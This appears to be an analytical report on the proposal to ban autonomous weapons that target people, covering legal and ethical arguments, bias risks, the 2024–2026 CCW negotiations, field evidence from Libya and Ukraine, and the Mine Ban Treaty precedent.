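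Better software might recognise many of these signs, and frightened soldiers misread them too. The timing of the human decision would still be a problem. The officer decided to use force before the soldier entered the valley, and could not have known that this soldier would be lying wounded a few minutes later. Someone watching a screen could switch off the gun, but perhaps not before the second shot. If a person had to assess the soldier before each shot, the gun would no longer be an autonomous weapon.

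Moyes does not claim that existing law plainly forbids such a gun, and in the podcast he described his legal analysis as conservative. In his 2019 paper, he wrote that a system that targets people might be permissible under existing rules only where an army had effectively excluded civilians, and that states had not explicitly agreed even on this. The valley meets that condition. An artillery barrage can also kill wounded soldiers whom the gunners cannot see, so the possibility of hitting a wounded soldier does not by itself settle whether the gun is legal.

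Moyes proposes the ban partly as a precaution to protect the law itself. The law leaves it to human judgement in each case to decide who is a target, but a weapon that sorts people into targets and non-targets fixes those labels in advance. Moyes fears that the more armies rely on fixed labels, the more the labels will spread through the rest of the law. He offers little direct evidence for this prediction, but it explains why he wants a ban before such weapons become common.

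The ICRC bases its call for a ban more firmly on existing law. It finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of violations. It also warns that using them in swarms could amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Even so, it wants a new treaty to make the prohibition explicit, and *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), an ICRC blog post from December, urges states to return to the idea. Moyes and the ICRC both want a new rule, so their disagreement matters mainly for how a government could resist it. A state that believes its weapon would comply with existing law has an answer to much of the ICRC's argument but not to Moyes's.

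### Telling a weapon what to spare

Some proposals would give a weapon a second profile, describing things it must not hit. Moyes writes the rule as "Target profile is x, unless the proximity of y or z". For example, a munition might strike an object with the heat shape of a vehicle unless its sensors detected a medical emblem nearby. Moyes sees several dangers in this, although it appears only to benefit civilians.

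A rule that spares only recognised ambulances can reverse the presumption that people and objects are civilian. The law requires an attacker to have evidence that something is a military target, but this rule puts the burden on civilians to display something the weapon can recognise, and many vehicles that carry the wounded have no visible markings. Fighters could also exploit the rule, which might weaken the protection that the red cross and red crescent emblems now give. Sharkey told the Lords about US marines in Afghanistan who were about to shoot a group of insurgents but lowered their guns when they noticed the group was carrying a coffin. He said that "all insurgents would be carrying coffins" if a weapon were trained to spare people with them.

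Moyes is also concerned that a weapon with such a profile would seem safe enough to use where commanders know little about who is present. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes and kills ten civilians. A weapon that halved the deaths per strike would reduce the total to five, but if the army trusted it enough to make 300 strikes, 15 civilians would die. Moyes has no figures to show that armies would react this way, so the example shows only that greater accuracy per strike is not enough to prove that a weapon saves lives.

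Moyes does not reject every profile of this kind. For example, a ship's missile-defence system could stop firing when the radar signature of an aircraft was about to cross its line of fire. Civilian objects in that setting are few and easy to identify, so he thinks people could control the system effectively, as long as they did not supervise it less because of the feature. He suggests commanders should estimate the likely civilian harm as if the feature did not exist. This rule keeps the extra safeguard and removes much of the temptation to attack more often. It also meets the objection about the presumption of civilian status, because the commander must still establish that the target is military.

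### Bias in who becomes a target

A weapon that selects people may make more mistakes about some groups than others. Brehm points to "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of men whose behaviour fits a pattern associated with terrorism but whose identities the attackers do not know. People took part in the decision before every strike, so these were not autonomous attacks, but they show an army using patterns as a substitute for legal status. Critics argued that the categories used did not match the law's definitions of who may be attacked, and that they weakened the protection of civilian men of "military age" in particular.

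The same bias could enter a machine through its training data. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) warns that software trained on historical military records, in which most fighters are men, could learn to treat men as likely combatants. Human operators are biased too, but the organisation argues that they can learn to check their biases and that others can hold them to account.

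The best-known error rates date from 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial face-analysis systems. The highest error rate was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women, according to *The risks of autonomous weapons* (2022). The systems classified people by gender, which is a different task from finding a fighter on a battlefield. The results showed that commercial software could fail some groups far more often than others, but they don't predict how a weapon would perform in 2026. *The risks of autonomous weapons* acknowledges that nobody had documented bias in autonomous weapons themselves, because no army had used them on a large scale.

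Disability presents a harder technical problem, because disabled people differ from each other in many ways. Human Rights Watch warns that a weapon's software might mistake a shiny cane held close to the body for a gun. A deaf person might not hear a spoken warning, and a blind person could not follow a visual one. The organisation also describes a researcher's test of an AI model that a weapon could use. The model would have applied force to a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards. Adding more data increased the model's confidence in its mistake. A future model might handle this case, but the test shows that more data does not always correct an error.

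Bias is mainly an objection to weapons that select some people and not others. A sentry gun that fires at every human shape will kill a person holding a cane or a rifle, so it does not need to distinguish between the two.

### Which objections would survive

If a future weapon could recognise surrender, injury and assistive devices better than an attentive soldier, and was equally reliable for every group, the arguments about misread gestures and unequal error rates would lose most of their force. So would much of the argument about civilian-free zones, since an army would have less need to clear an area before using the weapon. Accurate recognition would not make every strike safe. Moffett (2026) reports in *Faster, not wiser* that a Russian drone trained to hit fuel canisters miscalculated its flight path and killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. But engineers can reduce such errors too.

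More accurate weapons could increase the risk of more attacks, because commanders would have more reason to trust them. The objection that no person judges the individual case would be just as strong. A machine that tracked every change in a soldier's condition would no longer rely on fixed labels, but it would still replace a person's judgement. Moyes and the ICRC both hold that the law places its duties on people, who cannot pass them to a machine. Whether that should outweigh a proven saving of lives is a moral question, closely related to the one about dignity.

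Arkin and Moyes therefore disagree about what evidence could change the rule. In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin proposes that armies should accept the technology once it can cause fewer noncombatant casualties than soldiers do. A fair version of this test would also count harm to wounded and surrendering soldiers, and harm from any additional attacks that the weapon encouraged. Moyes would not lift the ban even if a weapon passed. When Lord Sarfraz asked him about a safer, "smart" landmine, he replied that similar arguments had failed when states negotiated the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

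The technical objections alone support something like Arkin's moratorium, which could end when a weapon passed a demanding test. To justify a permanent ban, Moyes needs either the moral argument or his claim that a clear prohibition protects the law better than case-by-case testing. That claim has some practical appeal, because armies would probably run the tests themselves and keep much of the data secret.

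## Have governments accepted the ban, and are such weapons already in use?

States have not agreed to ban autonomous weapons that target people. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) failed to start negotiating a treaty that could contain such a ban.

The ICRC gave the proposal its most influential backing in May 2021, when it called on states to rule out using autonomous weapons against people. It also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot predict, and for limits on all others, which is close to the treaty Moyes had sketched in 2019. Austria and Palestine took up the idea in 2023 papers for the CCW's expert group. In August 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was close to crossing a moral red line, "the autonomous targeting of humans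 by machines" (Al-Monitor, 2026).

### The expert group's draft

From 2024 to 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on a "set of elements of an instrument", a phrase that left open whether the result would be a treaty. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand, so a sentry gun that fires at human heat shapes fits this description.

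The draft forbids attacks on civilians with these weapons, and any use whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It does not ban targeting people as such. It mentions combatants only once, in a clause familiar from older treaties that leaves them under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Moyes could appeal to that clause, but it does not prohibit any particular weapon.

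Another provision came closer to his position by advising states to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objects", a term that does not cover soldiers. However, its stated purpose was to reduce harm to civilians, and it was in a list of measures that states "should" take. The provision was absent from the draft that the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, circulated in July 2026. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC objected in August to the provision's removal and to the lack of a ban on targeting humans.

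The ICRC proposed a new paragraph that would prohibit the development and use of weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The first part closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, and the second uses the term "target profile", as Moyes's 2019 paper does. Like the ICRC's earlier wording, the paragraph covers use as well as design.

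The working paper adds two concerns to the ICRC's legal case. Police and other security forces might adopt these weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort, and armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify them. The CCW regulates armed conflict, so a ban under it would address these risks mainly by discouraging armies and manufacturers from developing the weapons.

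The ICRC called the existing draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations, but said that any eventual treaty would need the missing rules. This was a sensible tactic if the main danger was losing the negotiations altogether, but the ICRC was also telling governments that they could begin without accepting the ban.

Robert in den Bosch, the chair, presented a revised draft on 3 September. He did not mention the ICRC's proposal when he went through the main changes, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had deleted one paragraph, which covered manufacturing among other things, because some delegations thought the word "shall" sounded like treaty language. Austria and Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum, and Brazil warned against weakening it further. None of the three asked for a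 ban on targeting people in these first reactions, though the chair had told delegations not to list everything they wanted.

The next day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the two countries' opposition had put agreement in doubt. The group adopted its report by consensus that same day. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same preparatory meeting, In den Bosch summarised the adopted text as covering a definition, human judgement and control, risk reduction and accountability. The summary does not mention a ban on targeting people.

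### The November conference

Support for a treaty had grown quickly during the year. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reported that the number of states ready to negotiate from the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March, after a group of African states and others joined the call. By September, Human Rights Watch (2026) put the number at 76, including 70 CCW members. The CCW's 128 members met for its Review Conference from 16 to 21 November. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots announced a total of 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

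These totals measure support for negotiations or for a binding instrument. Some of the governments counted may not want the instrument to ban targeting people, so 98 is not necessarily the number of states that back Moyes's proposal. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations. At least two of these seven countries, Austria and Brazil, had been willing in September to build on a draft without the ban.

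Russia delayed the conference on its first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed a five-year period for discussing voluntary guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Talks continued until 4.30 on Saturday morning, when the delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably.

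Løvold (2026) describes the closed-door bargaining in more detail in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter from Lex International, an advocacy group that criticised the outcome. At about 2 a.m. the text on the screen would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3.30.

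For Moyes's proposal, losing the reference to prohibitions may matter more than losing the word "negotiate". Løvold writes that earlier in the week delegates had discussed an instrument that would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". Moyes does not base the ban on existing law, so an instrument limited to codifying that law could include many of the duties he proposes for commanders but leave out the ban.

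Russia's delegate told the September preparatory meeting that Russia saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that each state should decide how to keep human control, according to the United Nations transcript. In March, the United States would not accept even the term "human control", according to WILPF. Because the new mandate also requires consensus, either country can block the ban again before 2028.

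States that want the ban could pursue it another way. Stop Killer Robots pointed out in August that a majority of CCW members can convene a negotiating conference under Article 8 of the convention, but that would not guarantee an agreed text. Human Rights Watch (2022) had already concluded that the CCW was unlikely to produce a treaty because it relied on consensus and had no deadlines, and examined alternatives. Willing states could write the ban into their own treaty, as states did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. Russia and the United States would probably not join, so the ban's value would depend partly on how it affected the armies of states that had never accepted it.

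### Are armies using these weapons?

Moyes argued in the 2021 podcast by Minor and colleagues that states should act while these weapons were still rare and nobody had made "huge investments" in them. Sentry guns had an autonomous mode that went unused, which Minor took as a sign of an emerging norm. That October, Moyes told the CCW that some national policies distinguish between weapons that target equipment and weapons that target people. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive, for example, exempted some supervised defensive weapons from senior-level review, but not if they selected humans as targets. The directive did not ban weapons that target people.

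The claim that armies barely used such weapons was true in 2021 only if landmines were excluded. Moyes acknowledged that exception, but it has grown much larger because Russia has laid anti-personnel mines across wide areas of Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in 2022. One type, the POM-3, detects approaching footsteps with a seismic sensor and plainly falls within the proposed ban.

The best-known claim about a more advanced weapon comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that drones or autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces and their supply convoys in 2020. The panel wrote that the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. Many news reports presented this as the first time an autonomous drone had killed people, but the panel did not establish that the Kargu-2 was working autonomously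 in any particular attack, or that such an attack killed anyone. The manufacturer, STM, said the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. The episode shows only that an army may have had the capability.

The evidence is much better for drones in Ukraine that finish an attack after a person has chosen the target. The pilot sees a vehicle or soldier on a video feed and locks on, and software then steers the drone through the last part of its flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported that such guidance could raise the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%. She found that people still made the important decisions and that fully autonomous warfare had not arrived.

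These drones resemble the homing missiles in Moyes's 2019 model, and his ban would not normally cover them, because a person has chosen the target. The ban would apply if the software lost the chosen soldier and was free to pick another. The case for exempting the drones would also weaken as the flight after lock-on grew longer, since the soldier might surrender or collapse in the meantime.

Evidence of drones that find their own targets is weaker. In 2023 the Ukrainian maker of the Saker Scout told *New Scientist* that its drones had attacked on a small scale without an operator, using software trained to recognise tanks and other military equipment. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. The first account comes from the drone's manufacturer and the second from a government at war with Russia,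 though the agency had examined captured hardware. Neither account shows that a drone was using a profile meant to represent people. The Zaporizhzhia strike doesn't show this either, because the Russian drone was trained to hit fuel canisters.

Later statements are more confident but not much more specific. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* calls autonomous weapons "already a reality", which is true of the broad category. According to ABC News, activists said that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few instances but had not been widely rolled out. NPR describes the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, still controlled remotely by people. It also cites a UN figure that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. That figure shows how deadly drones have become, but it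 is not evidence that machines chose the victims.

Apart from mines, the public record up to late 2026 gives some support to Moyes's claim that armies have not widely adopted weapons that pick out people. His claim about investment is much weaker now than when he made it. Armies now buy drones in very large numbers, and software that can follow a soldier whom a pilot has selected already does part of what is needed to find one without a pilot's help. Forgoing that next step would be a bigger sacrifice for armies now than in 2021.

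### Need, inspection and rivals

The military need for autonomous weapons is clearest where jamming cuts pilots off from their drones. The proposed ban would still let an army use autonomous drones against tanks, but many attacks in Ukraine involve small groups of soldiers on foot. Commanders would lose a useful weapon if they could not send drones beyond radio range to search for these soldiers. Autonomy could also let one person supervise many drones or guns, which appeals to an army short of soldiers.

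The ban would still allow other ways to deal with jamming. A pilot can choose a soldier and let the software complete the attack, or control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect. Both sides in Ukraine use such cables. The cables limit a drone's range and can snag or break, so the military argument remains, but they reduce what an army would lose by keeping a person in the decision.

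Checking compliance is harder. An inspector could confirm that a Super aEgis II has a gun, sensors and a control for human approval, but not that its owner would never install software to bypass that approval. Similarly, the parts in drone wreckage may show that the drone could recognise people without showing whether a pilot chose the victim.

The expert group's draft offers partial remedies. The December 2025 GGE on LAWS text advises states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies and selects targets. The July draft also required traceability, a requirement the ICRC wanted to keep. Reliable records could help investigators reconstruct an attack, but the army would normally hold those records and could alter or withhold them. Detecting a secret change of mode under a treaty would require outside access to the records or a great deal of trust.

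A government may also fear that it would obey the ban while its enemy ignored it. NPR lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the states reluctant to accept binding rules. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, told NPR that individuals, armed groups and criminals could buy or even build autonomous weapons. This is a reason to limit the trade, but it also means a treaty among states could not keep the weapons out of every conflict.

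Moyes does not expect every rival state to sign a treaty. In the podcast by Minor and colleagues, he argues that broad duties need years of collective interpretation, while a simple rule against machines targeting people would immediately mark the practice as "morally repugnant". He predicts that states outside the treaty would then face pressure to comply. Much of his practical case depends on this prediction, because compliance would be hard to verify and the major powers are unlikely to join.

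### What happened with landmines

The Mine Ban Treaty is the obvious test case for such a ban, because it prohibits one kind of weapon that targets people and several of the largest military powers never joined. It forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. States negotiated it outside the CCW after talks there produced only restrictions on mines. More than 160 states joined, but China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States did not.

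For about two decades the treaty's record supported Moyes's case. The legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and the number of producing countries fell from more than 50 to about a dozen. The United States did not join but hardly used these mines after the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty was not the only cause of these changes, since Congress had already halted American exports in 1992, and public revulsion at the injuries helped bring about both the halt and the treaty. Even so, governments that had never accepted the ban came to see mines as politically damaging.

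That pressure did not stop Russia from using anti-personnel mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply such mines to Ukraine, although Ukraine belonged to the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then decided to leave, citing the threat from Russia, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not provide for.

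The stigma was therefore weakest for states that feared invasion by a neighbour outside the treaty, and these states also have the strongest reasons to want autonomous weapons along their borders. But the stigma still had some effect. Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay in the treaty, as did the great majority of members. The five that left gave public notice and had to defend their decisions, whereas without a treaty they could have bought mines with little explanation.

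Moyes's proposed ban would have to create revulsion before there are many victims, and it would have to influence states that reject it. The campaign against mines had an advantage on the first point, because it could point to many thousands of people who had been killed or lost limbs. The ICRC responds by citing the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted before those weapons came into widespread use. The protocol is a good precedent for acting early, but it provides less evidence that a ban can influence states that reject it, because the major military powers accepted the protocol.

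The other disadvantage is that violations would be harder to prove. A photograph of an anti-personnel mine in a field is strong evidence that somebody broke the rule, but nobody can tell from a photograph of a drone striking a soldier whether a pilot selected that soldier. An army could deny the violation and keep much of its reputation. Stigma would probably work better on conduct that creates a public record, such as a manufacturer advertising a sentry gun that fires at people without human approval, or a government ordering one.
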